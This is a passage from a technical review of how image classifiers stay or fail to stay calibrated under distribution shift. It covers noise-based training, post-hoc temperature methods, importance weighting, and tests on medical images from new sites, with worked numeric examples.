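The warm-up also improved accuracy, but that doesn't explain the better calibration. When Cheon and Paik compared networks at points in training where their accuracy was the same, the warmed-up ones were still better calibrated. The result also held with feedback alignment, an alternative training method that some researchers consider closer to how brains learn.

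After training on CIFAR-10, the warmed-up networks gave house numbers lower confidence than the ordinary networks did, and they separated the two datasets with a higher AUROC, again with P below 0.001. This is a fair test of transfer, because neither the noise nor the photographs in training looked like house numbers. It is also an easy test, since Hein and colleagues' method worked on house numbers but failed on CIFAR-100 photographs, which Cheon and Paik did not try.

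### Whether the warm-up works in larger networks

Cheon and Paik varied the depth from two to six layers and the training set from 500 to 32,000 photographs. The warm-up lowered the ECE in every combination, and most in deep networks with little data, where overconfidence was worst. That trend is encouraging, but their largest network had about a million weights, and none of their networks had convolutions. A ResNet-50 is a convolutional network with about 25 million weights.

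They acknowledge the small scale and expect the result to extend to larger models, since all classifiers output a set of probabilities. This argument seems weak, because a shared output format doesn't guarantee that the effect of starting with even probabilities will last through hundreds of passes over a million photographs. KAIST goes further and expects the technique to be useful for initializing nearly all deep learning models, a claim the preprint's experiments don't come close to testing.

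There is also some evidence against their broader claim that random initial weights are *the* underlying cause of overconfidence. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* describes a ResNet-50 whose calibration got worse in the later part of training, and Guo and colleagues saw a similar pattern. If the initial weights were the only cause, we would expect calibration to be worst near the start. Initial overconfidence may well matter for small networks trained briefly on little data, but much less for the networks people deploy. This could be tested fairly easily by giving a ResNet-50 the same warm-up and tracking its ECE throughout training.

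*Slumbering to Precision* (2026) describes a "sleep" phase after training, in which the network receives noise generated from the statistics of its inputs. Its weights then change by a rule similar to Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. The phase uses no labels, and the paper reports a lower ECE.

### GUIDE, a second model trained on rising noise

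Someone who has only the finished classifier can't change how it was trained. In *Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum*, Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026) leave the classifier unchanged and train a second, smaller model to judge how uncertain the classifier should be. They call the method GUIDE and first described it in a 2025 preprint, *Guided Uncertainty Learning Using a Post-Hoc Evidential Meta-Model*.

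GUIDE first traces each of the classifier's answers back through its layers to find which features and pixels contributed most. It then keeps the smallest set of layers that accounts for a chosen share of the total contribution, such as 90%, and the second model uses the features in those layers.

The next step makes a series of damaged copies of each training image by turning pixels black or white. (This is impulse noise, not Gaussian.) The share of damaged pixels at stage t is

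sₜ = 1 − exp(−γt)

where γ sets how fast the noise builds up. The undamaged image is stage 0. The pixels that mattered most to the classifier are the likeliest to go first, and a pixel that has been damaged at one stage stays damaged at the next.

Each copy gets a softened label:

ỹₜ = (1 − s̃ₜ)y + s̃ₜ/K, with s̃ₜ = sₜ(1 − cₜ²/2)

where cₜ is the original classifier's confidence in the true class on that copy. This is label smoothing again, except that the amount of smoothing now depends on the image. Take ten classes and a copy with half its pixels damaged. If the classifier still gives the true class 0.9, the target for that class is 0.73. If it gives only 0.2, the target is 0.56. When nearly every pixel is damaged and the classifier is down to 0.1, the target is about 0.10, an even split. Early in training the second model sees mostly clean images, and later mostly noisy ones.

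The second model outputs an amount of evidence αₖ for each class, always greater than 1, instead of a softmax. The probability of a class is its share of the total. With ten classes, if every amount is close to 1, the model has almost no evidence and is undecided. An amount of 91 for "cat" and about 1 for each of the others gives "cat" a probability of 0.91. The total is small for an image with no evidence for any class and large for one with strong evidence for two classes, so it distinguishes the two cases. An extra penalty discourages a large total when the probabilities disagree with the softened label.

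Barker and colleagues report headline figures of about 77% for detecting out-of-distribution images and 80% for detecting adversarial attacks, which are small changes made to fool a classifier. They also report that performance on ordinary images doesn't suffer. Their preprint compares GUIDE with several other add-on methods over ten trials, on images of digits, clothing, house numbers, flowers and weeds, and on both CIFAR sets.

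Some of the preprint's results are hard to interpret, however, because it defines "near" out-of-distribution sets as those that share some classes with the training set. An image from a shared class has a right answer, so a method that rejects it may be discarding a correct prediction. Bitterwolf and colleagues found the same contamination in the ImageNet test sets, but the preprint includes it by definition.

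GUIDE's graded labels come closer to calibration than labels that always split confidence evenly across classes, since they set intermediate confidence targets for partly damaged images. But the formula that sets each target uses only the classifier's confidence in the true class on that one picture. In the example above, the target for a half-damaged picture was 0.73, and it would be the same whether the classifier got 90% or 50% of such pictures right. Detection figures don't measure whether the resulting confidence matches accuracy on damaged photographs.

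### Which kinds of training noise improve calibration

Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Noise*, compared adding noise to the inputs, labels, activations, weights and gradients during training, under the same conditions. Their image classifiers were a simple fully connected network and ResNets, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet. For each method they tried 50 settings and trained with the best one three times. They measured the ECE on ordinary test images and on copies with 19 types of damage at five levels of severity.

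The comparison included Gaussian noise, dropout, label smoothing, mixup and two methods that only transform the image. Weak augmentation crops and flips the image at random, while AugMix applies a series of image-processing operations to it. These two methods performed best overall on ordinary images, followed by dropout. On CIFAR-10, they cut the ECE to between a third and a half of its value when training without noise. Label smoothing and mixup improved accuracy across the image datasets but, to the researchers' surprise, not calibration. On CIFAR-10, both made the ECE worse, as did adding Gaussian noise to the activations.

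Most methods still improved accuracy on damaged images but generally did not lower the ECE. AugMix was an exception on CIFAR-10, where it cut the ECE to a third, while dropout and Gaussian noise in the weights or activations raised it by a few percentage points. Adding random noise during training evidently does not reliably reduce overconfidence on damaged photographs, even when some of the damage is itself random noise.

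Mixup did not improve calibration on ordinary images, but it gave the best calibration on damaged ones. Mixup can leave a network underconfident on clean photographs, so the cancellation described in the previous section may explain this result. That is only a guess, because the study did not recalibrate the networks before testing them.

Ferianc and colleagues also checked whether the methods that did best on clean images did best on damaged ones. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. Averaged over the four image datasets, tau was 0.86 for accuracy but only 0.50 for ECE. For ECE, it was 1 on SVHN, 0.25 on CIFAR-100 and 0.12 on Tiny-ImageNet. At 0.12, the method with the lower ECE on clean images also has the lower ECE on damaged ones in only 56% of pairs, so choosing a training method for its calibration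 on damaged images requires testing it on such images.

### When the network has trained on the test

The main objection to all these methods is that a network may learn to recognise only the noise it trained on. Comparing neighbouring pixels is enough to detect most static. A network that learned only this shortcut would pass any test on similar static but remain as overconfident about images of doughnuts as before. Hein and colleagues' blurring makes this shortcut harder to use, but their CIFAR-100 result suggests that the network learned another.

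Ferianc and colleagues recount a similar result for accuracy on noisy photographs. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on one type of noise could beat people at classifying pictures with that noise, but not with other types. People cope with many types without special training. Kang and colleagues confirmed in 2019 that robustness to one type does not necessarily transfer to another.

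The same objection applies to AugMix, because its operations may resemble some of the damage in the test. Ferianc and colleagues therefore also tested it on black-and-white sketches of Tiny-ImageNet's classes, which don't resemble processed photographs. AugMix ranked about as well on the sketches as on the damaged images in accuracy, ECE and log loss. This is the most direct answer to the objection among the experiments in this section, because the sketches have correct labels, so the test can measure calibration and not just low confidence.

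The other studies answer it only in part. Hein and colleagues tested their method on photographs similar to the training set, which is the right test, and it failed. Outlier Exposure passed on a range of new image sets, though it is unclear how new their subjects were. The warm-up passed on house numbers alone. None of these three methods was tested on labelled, damaged photographs, so their effect on calibration for such images is unknown.

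A developer who trains on noise can at least avoid the crudest version of the mistake, testing on the same kind of noise, by keeping some kinds of synthetic image out of training. If the network was trained on Gaussian and uniform noise, Bitterwolf and colleagues' stripes, colour blobs and black frames can still test it. Their Gaussian noise images no longer can, so a good score on those should count as a training result.

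## Adjusting confidence after training

Temperature scaling is the usual way to recalibrate a classifier without retraining it, but Ovadia and colleagues found that it helped least where calibration was worst. Several groups have tried to improve the method by fitting the temperature to more varied images or by using different temperatures for different images or image sources.

### Why one temperature stops fitting

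Suppose a two-class classifier gives its chosen class a logit 4 above the other on every clear photograph and 3 above on every foggy one. It is right on 90% of the clear photographs and 65% of the foggy ones. (In a real network the lead varies from image to image.)

| Photographs | Accuracy | Confidence, T = 1 | Confidence, T = 1.82 | Confidence, T = 4.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
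| Foggy | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.65 |

A temperature of 1.82, fitted to clear photographs, closes a gap of 0.08 between confidence and accuracy. Fog widens the unadjusted gap to 0.30 because it lowers accuracy by 25 points and confidence by only 3, and the same temperature still leaves a gap of 0.19. The foggy photographs need a temperature of 4.85, which would make the classifier badly underconfident on the clear ones.

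The fitted temperature fails when accuracy falls and the logits don't shrink to match. If fog had reduced the lead to 1.13, a temperature of 1.82 would have given the correct confidence, 0.65, despite the lower accuracy.

Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, trace the failure to the ratio of wrong to right answers in the held-out set, which strongly affects the fitted temperature. In the original ImageNet held-out set, a ResNet-152 gave about 27 wrong answers for every 100 right ones. Zou and colleagues drew new sets with other ratios from the same images, and temperatures fitted to them worked well on ordinary photographs only if the ratio was close to the original. The ratio can't be the whole explanation, because the fog that reduced the lead to 1.13 would also have raised the ratio.

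### Fitting to noisy copies

Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, damage the held-out images before fitting:

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the held-out images, and mark ten evenly spaced levels from there down to guessing.
2. For each level, search for the amount of Gaussian noise that lowers the accuracy to it.
3. Pool the ten copies of the held-out set, keeping the original labels.
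4. Fit a temperature, or any other recalibration method, to the pool.

This needs only the usual labelled held-out images. The tests used other kinds of damage, such as rotation and zoom for CIFAR-10, and blur, fog and compression for ImageNet. The table shows the average ECE for five of the eleven networks.

| Network | No recalibration | Temperature, ordinary fit | Temperature, noisy fit | Isotonic, ordinary fit | Isotonic, noisy fit |
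|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 17.6% | 4.9% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 20.2% | 17.6% | 8.3% | 19.0% | 9.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 13.0% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 5.7% | 4.5% | 9.3% | 12.2% | 2.9% |
| EfficientNet-B7, ImageNet | 9.2% | 13.5% | 7.4% | 13.2% | 4.9% |

The noisy copies improved isotonic regression on all eleven networks and temperature scaling on nine. For the ImageNet VGG19, they doubled the error of temperature scaling.

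They also made temperature scaling worse on ordinary images, where its calibration error was about as large as with no recalibration. In the fog example, the best single temperature for equal numbers of clear and foggy photographs is 2.64, which gives confidences of 0.82 on clear photographs and 0.76 on foggy ones. The gap between confidence and accuracy on clear photographs is 0.08, the same as before scaling, but the classifier is now underconfident. Isotonic regression fits a curve, so it can correct both groups by lowering 0.98 to 0.90 and 0.95 to 0.65. Tomani and colleagues found that it stayed well calibrated on ordinary images. It can change the classifier's answers, but this barely affected accuracy on ImageNet.

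### Distance to the training images

A more direct solution is to give each image its own temperature. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, raise it for images that are unlike the training set. Their density-aware calibration sets the temperature for image x to

T(x) = w₀ + Σₗ wₗ sₗ(x)

where sₗ(x) is the distance from the image to its k-th nearest training image, measured in the features of layer l. For CIFAR-10, k is 50. The weights wₗ can't be negative, so a greater distance never lowers the temperature. The method chooses them by minimising the squared error of the probabilities on ordinary held-out images, and a standard recalibration method then adjusts the result. It needs stored features from the training images (1% of them were enough for ImageNet) but no damaged or unfamiliar images.

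The test averaged the ECE over undamaged images and five levels of damage.

| Network | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | With distances added |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 34.4% | 11.5% | 6.5% |
| DenseNet-169, ImageNet | 13.3% | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| BiT-M, ImageNet | 11.7% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Xception, ImageNet | 30.5% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 3.8% | 4.2% | 3.8% |

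Adding distances to temperature scaling lowered the calibration error for all twelve networks, though by no more than 0.03 points for two of them. Temperature scaling alone made the vision transformer's calibration worse on average, and adding distances only reversed that increase in error.

The learned weights concentrated on a few layers, and never on the logits. This suggests that earlier layers contain information about reliability that the logits don't. But the method uses only ordinary images to learn how distance relates to errors, so it assumes that the same relation holds for damaged images much further away.

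Using the distances raised the AUROC of a temperature-scaled DenseNet-169 only slightly, from 84.9% to 85.5%, on photographs from 200 classes that are not in ImageNet.

### The overall size of the logits

Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, use the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. They measure it with the energy

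F = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

which is −4.07 for logits of 4, 1 and 0 and 5.93 for −6, −9 and −10. Ordinary training tends to give familiar images a low energy, and Kim and Kwon found that energy rose as damage lowered the accuracy.

Their method first fits an ordinary temperature T₀. It then adds a small set of unrelated images to the held-out ones and counts every answer on them as wrong. It fits one bell curve to the energies of the right answers and another to those of the wrong answers. For a new image, the temperature is

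T(x) = T₀ − θ₁ P_right(F) + θ₂ P_wrong(F)

where P_right and P_wrong are the heights of the two curves at the image's energy, and the method chooses θ₁ and θ₂ to minimise the squared error. An energy typical of wrong answers therefore raises the temperature. Both curves fall to zero far from their centres, however, so an image with a more extreme energy than any in the fitting set gets the ordinary temperature back.

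For CIFAR-10, the method used 5,000 ordinary images and only 100 unrelated ones (house numbers in the main test). For ImageNet, it used 12,500 ordinary images and 3,500 textures. The ECE of a DenseNet-201 on CIFAR-10, averaged over undamaged images and five levels of damage, was 4.5% with this method, 9.3% with temperature scaling and 12.9% with no recalibration. On ImageNet the improvement over temperature scaling was small, from 5.5% to 4.9%.

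Kim and Kwon also compared their energy method with density-aware calibration. On ImageNet-C, their method had an ECE of 4.96%, against 5.07% for the better of two density-aware combinations, a difference too small to matter. They report good synergy between the two approaches, but adding distances to the energy method improved only one of the three results. The ECE fell from 11.9% to 9.0% on CIFAR-100-C, but rose from 6.0% to 7.8% on CIFAR-10-C and from 5.0% to 5.7% on ImageNet-C.

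Roschewitz and colleagues argue that comparisons like these are unfair because the energy method is fitted with unrelated images and its competitors are not. When they tested simpler methods with the same images, the newer methods did not necessarily do better.

### Blending an easy and a hard calibrator

Zou and colleagues fit two calibrators and mix them according to how hard the new images seem to be. The first uses the ordinary held-out set. For the second, they keep all the wrong answers in that set and only a tenth as many right ones, which leaves an accuracy of 9%. If the calibrators are temperatures, the blend is

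1/T = α/T_easy + (1 − α)/T_hard

where α is the average confidence on the new images divided by the average confidence on the held-out ones. The method needs a batch of new images to calculate α, but no labels for them.

They tested it with splines on a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. They also fitted splines to noisy copies, as in the 2020 method. The "top images" are one of three versions of ImageNet-V2. These are the ECEs:

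| Test images | No recalibration | Splines | Splines, noisy fit | Splines, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, top images | 4.3% | 1.3% | 9.3% | 1.1% |
| ImageNet-V2, matched version | 9.5% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 17.9% | 13.1% | 2.9% | 6.9% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 24.6% | 19.6% | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 50.9% | 45.4% | 32.4% | 31.1% |

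Fitting to noisy copies greatly improved calibration on sketches and renditions but worsened it on the photographs most like the originals. The blend avoided that worsening and was best on four of the five sets. On the ordinary ImageNet test images, its ECE was very close to that of splines alone.

But α depends on the classifier's confidence, which may barely change when the images shift. In the fog example, α is 0.95/0.98, or 0.97. The hard calibrator would push every confidence down to 0.5, the lowest possible with two classes, so 1/T_hard is zero. Blending therefore raises the temperature only from 1.82 to 1.88, which lowers the confidence on foggy photographs from 0.84 to 0.83. Zou and colleagues likewise found that α was close to its best value for the matched version of ImageNet-V2 but further from it for the sketches and ImageNet-A. That may partly explain why the error on ImageNet-A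 stayed above 30%.

### Importance weighting under covariate shift

Some methods refit the calibrator using unlabelled images from the new source. Most assume covariate shift, in which the mix of images changes but the probability that a given image belongs to a given class does not.

Suppose the labelled held-out photographs are 80% clear and 20% foggy, and the new source has the reverse. Each clear photograph in the held-out set should then count a quarter as much as before, and each foggy one four times as much. In general, the weight of image x is

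γ(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

where the two p's are how common the image is in each source. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, proved that the average loss on the new source equals the γ-weighted average loss on the old one. The loss on an image depends on the image and its label. Under covariate shift each image keeps the same label probabilities, so only its frequency has to be corrected.

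With the leads and accuracies from the fog example, the weights raise the fitted temperature from 2.1 to 3.6. Average confidence on the new source is then 0.71, close to the accuracy of 0.70. The weights correct only the average, and the classifier is still underconfident on clear photographs and overconfident on foggy ones.

Nobody knows p_old and p_new for real photographs, so Pampari and Ermon train a second classifier to tell old images from new ones. If this classifier was trained on equal numbers of each and gives an image a 0.8 probability of being new, that image's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

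They first tested the idea with known weights. They took two CIFAR-10 classes in a ratio of 1 to 4 and changed it to 4 to 1. Ordinary temperature scaling had an ECE of 12.4% on the new mixture, the weighted version 3.0%, and a temperature fitted with labels from the new mixture 2.7%. (Strictly speaking, this changes the class shares. It counts as covariate shift only if each picture clearly belongs to one class.)

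Estimated weights were less reliable. Pampari and Ermon tested them on twelve transfers between art, clip art, product pictures and everyday photographs. Weighting improved temperature scaling in six transfers and worsened it in the other six. With Platt scaling, a more flexible relative of temperature scaling, weighting lowered the ECE in eleven transfers and left it unchanged in the twelfth.

Weighting also fails if the old source has no images like the new ones, because the denominator p_old(x) is then close to zero and the weight has no upper limit. Pampari and Ermon calculate the weights from features chosen to make the two sources look more alike, which reduces but does not remove the problem. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) combines weighting with learned features for the same reason.

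Unlabelled images can also help a classifier adapt to a new source. *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (2020) found that such adaptation raised accuracy but worsened calibration.

### Expectation consistency

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) show in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that, under covariate shift, a classifier calibrated on the old source is also calibrated on the new one if the average true chance of a right answer at every confidence level is the same in both. The whole mixture of images therefore doesn't need to match.

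If a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.8 to a group of photographs, half clear and half foggy, and labels all of the clear ones and 60% of the foggy ones correctly, its accuracy is 80% and it is calibrated on that group. If the foggy share rises to 80% and the confidence stays at 0.8, accuracy falls to 68% and the classifier is no longer calibrated. If the new photographs are instead all hazy and the classifier labels 80% of them correctly at the same confidence, it is still calibrated, even though none of them resemble the old ones.

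Their loss measures how far a classifier is from meeting this condition. It groups the images by confidence, takes the difference between the two sources' averages in each group, and weights that difference by the group's share of new images. An extra output layer, trained on labelled old images, estimates the true chances. The classifier then trains on this loss and the ordinary one together, so the method requires both retraining and unlabelled new images.

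In nine tests on digits, the networks trained on two datasets and faced a third. The new loss gave the lowest ECE of the methods without new labels in eight of the nine. The hardest target was SVHN, the house numbers:

| Method | ECE of LeNet-5 on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.9% |
| Temperature scaling | 61.3% |
| Importance weighting (TransCal) | 63.7% |
| Best other method without new labels | 23.7% |
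| Expectation consistency loss | 21.5% |
| Calibration with labels from SVHN | 1.0% |

Accuracy rose by 1.65 points. The new loss removed about two thirds of the error, but the result is still much worse than the result with labels. One likely reason is that the extra layer learned only from old images, and nothing checks its estimates on the new ones.

### When unlabelled images can't settle the question

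Covariate shift is an assumption, and unlabelled images can't confirm it. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 labelled scans, 400 of them from people with a disease. The disease causes a visible shadow in half of its cases, and healthy people never have the shadow, so 200 scans show it. Of the other 800, 200 come from people with the disease, so a calibrated classifier labels each of the 800 "healthy" with a confidence of 0.75.

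A second hospital sends 1,000 unlabelled scans, and 400 show the shadow. There are at least two possible reasons:

| | First hospital | Second hospital, covariate shift | Second hospital, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with a shadow, all diseased | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Scans without a shadow, diseased | 200 | 150 | 400 |
| Scans without a shadow, healthy | 600 | 450 | 200 |
| Right confidence in "healthy" when there is no shadow | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.33 |

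Under covariate shift, a scan without a shadow indicates the same chance of disease as before. This could happen if doctors refer people to the second hospital because an earlier scan showed a shadow. Under label shift, the disease is more common but looks the same, so half of the diseased people still have no shadow. The unlabelled scans are identical in the two cases, so any method that uses only these scans and the first hospital's labelled ones must give the same confidence in both, and must be wrong in at least one.

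Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that labelled images from the old source and unlabelled images from the new one determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new source only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible rule linking the new images to labels. The same limit applies to calibration, because a calibrated classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy. A method that guaranteed calibration without labels from the new source would therefore also reveal the classifier's accuracy there.

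Each assumption allows workable methods when it holds. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) assumes label shift and weights the old images by class. Here that approach would give 0.33, while importance weighting under covariate shift would give 0.75.

Methods without labels can still work well on the shifts people usually test. Garg and colleagues set a confidence threshold so that the share of ordinary images below it equals the classifier's error rate on those images. They then use the share of new images below the same threshold to estimate the error rate on the new images. Across damaged photographs, new collections and new subgroups, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. But the method would give the same estimate for both versions of the second hospital, where the true error rates are 15% and 40%. Labels for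 20 randomly chosen scans without a shadow would usually show which version is right, since about 15 of them would be healthy under covariate shift and about 7 under label shift.

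## Tests on images from new places, devices and populations

Labelled images from a new site show directly whether confidence still matches accuracy there, but they are expensive to collect. Adding artificial fog or noise to existing images is cheaper, but it changes only how the images look. At a new hospital or nature reserve, the equipment, the patients or animals, the share of each class and the labelling rules may all differ.

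Artificial damage can also fail to reproduce real changes in an image's appearance. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) tested models on images of white blood cells from several laboratories, which stain and scan their samples differently. Simulated changes in stain and colour hardly affected DinoBloom, a model pretrained on blood cells, but it did badly on images from a second scanner, so the simulated test alone would have missed the problem.

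### Eight tasks and 420 networks

Roschewitz and colleagues compared recalibration and training methods on eight tasks with real changes in image source. The tissue and camera-trap tasks come from WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021.

| Task | Classes | Familiar source | New sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (Living17) | 17 | Some varieties of each animal | Other varieties |
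| Objects and living things (Entity30) | 30 | Some varieties of each class | Other varieties |
| Camera traps | 182 | One set of locations | Other locations |
| Everyday objects (DomainNet) | 345 | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches, quick drawings |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | CheXpert collection | MIMIC-CXR collection |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | United States | France, India |
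| Breast density | 4 | One model of mammography machine | Five other models, and a second image type from the first |
| Tumour tissue | 2 | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals |

For each task, the researchers trained six network designs from random weights. They also fine-tuned foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data. They used four of these for each everyday task and five for each medical one. They trained every network in five ways, producing 240 networks trained from scratch and 180 fine-tuned ones.

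The five ways were the ordinary log loss, label smoothing, the entropy penalty, smoothing and the penalty together, and the focal loss:

loss = −(1 − p_y)^γ log p_y

Here p_y is the probability of the true class, and γ was 5 when p_y was below 0.2 and 3 otherwise. The extra factor shrinks the loss on images that the network already classifies confidently. When p_y is 0.9, the ordinary loss is 0.105 and the focal loss is only 0.0001, so becoming more confident barely reduces the focal loss.

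Roschewitz and colleagues used the same smoothing and penalty strengths on every task, chosen by average calibration on ordinary images. A developer without images from the new site couldn't tune them any better. The researchers then combined each of the five training methods with each of ten recalibration methods.

### Adding a few texture photographs

Kim and Kwon's energy-based method uses unrelated images. Roschewitz and colleagues gave simpler methods the same images by adding photographs of textures to the held-out set. They set the target for each texture to an equal probability for every class, then fitted the temperature to the combined set. For most methods and tasks, adding about one texture for every ten ordinary images gave a good compromise between calibration on familiar sources and on new ones.

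Temperature scaling with textures was the most consistent method across tasks and at least as good as the energy-based one. In statistical tests, methods fitted with textures differed significantly from those fitted without them, but not from one another. Density-aware calibration helped considerably on mammograms, made some methods worse on tissue slides, and changed little on several other tasks.

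Pictures of textures can help calibrate a mammogram classifier because, when a single temperature is fitted, they affect only how far it lowers confidence overall. Suppose the two-class classifier from the previous section, which has a lead of 4 on clear photographs and 3 on foggy ones, also has a lead of 4 on textures. Adding textures equal in number to 10% of the held-out clear photographs raises the fitted temperature from 1.82 to 2.17.

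| Photographs | Accuracy | Confidence, fitted without textures | Confidence, fitted with textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Foggy | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The gap on foggy photographs shrinks from 0.19 to 0.15, but a gap of 0.04 appears on clear ones. Roschewitz and colleagues found this kind of trade-off in five of the eight tasks. With textures, calibration error fell on new sources but sometimes rose substantially on familiar ones.

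This looks much like the cancellation that made some newer networks seem robust on ImageNet-C. The Brier score improved on the new sources, but that doesn't rule out cancellation, because lowering an overconfident classifier's confidence also improves it. The method is still useful to someone who expects a shift and accepts some underconfidence before it happens.

### Training methods and foundation models

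Without recalibration, networks trained from scratch with both label smoothing and the entropy penalty had the lowest ECE on the new sources in seven of the eight tasks, and the lowest Brier score in six. On Living17 and Entity30, their ECE was half that of ordinarily trained networks. Neither technique was as consistent alone. After recalibration, no training method reliably beat the ordinary log loss, so Roschewitz and colleagues advise using the combination only when nobody will recalibrate the network.

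Fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated on new sources than networks trained from scratch, whatever the recalibration method. They were also more accurate, which accounts for part of their better Brier scores. Size doesn't explain their better calibration, because larger networks tended to be worse calibrated among those trained from scratch, and a vision transformer pretrained as DINOv2 was better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch.

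Recalibration was still necessary after pretraining. For the fine-tuned models, temperature scaling with textures gave the best average over familiar and new sources in six of the eight tasks. Combining smoothing and the penalty gave the lowest uncorrected error on new sources in six tasks, compared with seven for networks trained from scratch, but often did worse on familiar images.

### Recalibrating an ensemble

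Roschewitz and colleagues also built ensembles of three networks drawn at random from those they had trained. With every recalibration method, the ensembles were better calibrated on new sources than their member networks. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models did best overall.

Fitting a temperature to each ensemble member before averaging their predictions gave a lower ECE on images from new sources than fitting one temperature to the average. On familiar images, it usually gave a higher ECE.

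A simple example suggests why. Imagine three two-class networks that are each right 90% of the time, always report 0.9, and make their mistakes independently. Their combined answer is right 97% of the time. Its average confidence is only 0.83, because the confidence drops to 0.63 whenever one network disagrees with the other two. A temperature fitted after averaging would remove this underconfidence, which is right for familiar images but leaves less room for accuracy to fall at a new site. (Real networks share many of their mistakes, so the effect is smaller.)

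Texture photographs, which had helped single networks, often made ensembles' calibration worse. The error on new sources rose for eye disease, mammograms and tissue slides, and the harm was greater on familiar images. One possible reason is that averaging already lowers confidence and the textures lower it too far, but this can't fully explain the harm, which also occurred when the temperature was fitted after averaging. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend applying ordinary temperature scaling, without textures, to each member before averaging.

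### Blood cells under another scanner

Sharma and Tapadiva used 15 pretrained networks, including general and medical ones, and left their weights unchanged. They trained a simple classifier on each network's features to identify five types of white blood cell, using about 70% of 10,298 images from one collection. They tested each classifier on the remaining images and on three other collections, which gives 45 combinations of network and new collection.

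On the familiar collection the average ECE was 0.004. On the others it was 0.35:

| Adjustment | Average ECE on new sources |
|---|---|
| None | 0.35 |
| Temperature fitted on the familiar source | 0.32 |
| Balanced rescaling of features | 0.29 |
| Balanced rescaling and familiar-source temperature | 0.25 |
| Temperature fitted with labels from the new source | 0.07 |

The temperature fitted on familiar-source images was close to 1 because there was almost no miscalibration to correct. The excellent ECE on those images did not predict the failure on new sources, where the average log loss was 3.2, twice the 1.61 that a program would get by giving each of the five cell types a probability of 0.2.

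The balanced rescaling shifts and stretches each feature to offset the change of scanner. It uses unlabelled new images and gives every predicted cell type the same weight, so that the most common cells don't dominate the averages. This improved calibration, but a single number fitted with local labels improved it far more. That number doesn't correct wrong answers, though, and accuracy had also fallen badly. Two versions of DinoBloom recognised only 16% to 20% of lymphocytes, an important cell type, and mistook many of the rest for neutrophils.

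The result on familiar images may look slightly better than it should. The collections don't consistently identify patients, so Sharma and Tapadiva split the images at random, and cells from one person could appear in both the training and test sets.

### Eyes in India and France

Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026), in *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, trained small classifiers to decide whether a patient's diabetic eye disease needed referral to a specialist. They trained the classifiers on 3,662 retinal photographs from India and tested them on 1,744 from France. The classifiers used features from three pretrained networks with fixed weights: MedSigLIP, trained on medical images with text; RETFound, trained on retinal images; and EfficientNet-B0, trained on ImageNet.

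All results below include temperature scaling fitted in India. The AUROC here is the chance that an eye needing referral gets a higher disease probability than one that doesn't need it.

| Network | ECE, India | ECE, France | AUROC, India | AUROC, France | Brier score, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | 0.014 | 0.109 | 98.5% | 91.5% | 0.127 |
| RETFound | 0.018 | 0.086 | 98.4% | 69.7% | 0.185 |
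| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.022 | 0.149 | 98.1% | 74.5% | 0.182 |

All three classifiers became overconfident, and their expected calibration error (ECE) rose at least fourfold. Scaling with the temperature fitted on images from India changed the ECE on images from France by no more than 0.014.

RETFound had the lowest ECE in France but was the worst at telling which eyes needed referral. Its probabilities were clustered near one half, which keeps the calibration error low but gives a doctor little information. Its Brier score, like EfficientNet-B0's, was only slightly better than the 0.193 that a program would score by giving every eye a probability of 0.262, the proportion of French eyes that needed referral. This study calculates the Brier score from the probability of "needs referral" alone, so its values are half as large as under the definition given earlier.

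RETFound did poorly here despite its pretraining on retinal images. Poyrazer and colleagues note that it had done much better on the same transfer, with an AUROC of 82.2%, when its developers fine-tuned the whole network. MedSigLIP's advantage is hard to attribute to pretraining alone, because its images had four times as many pixels.

### When calibration holds, and when it fails the other way

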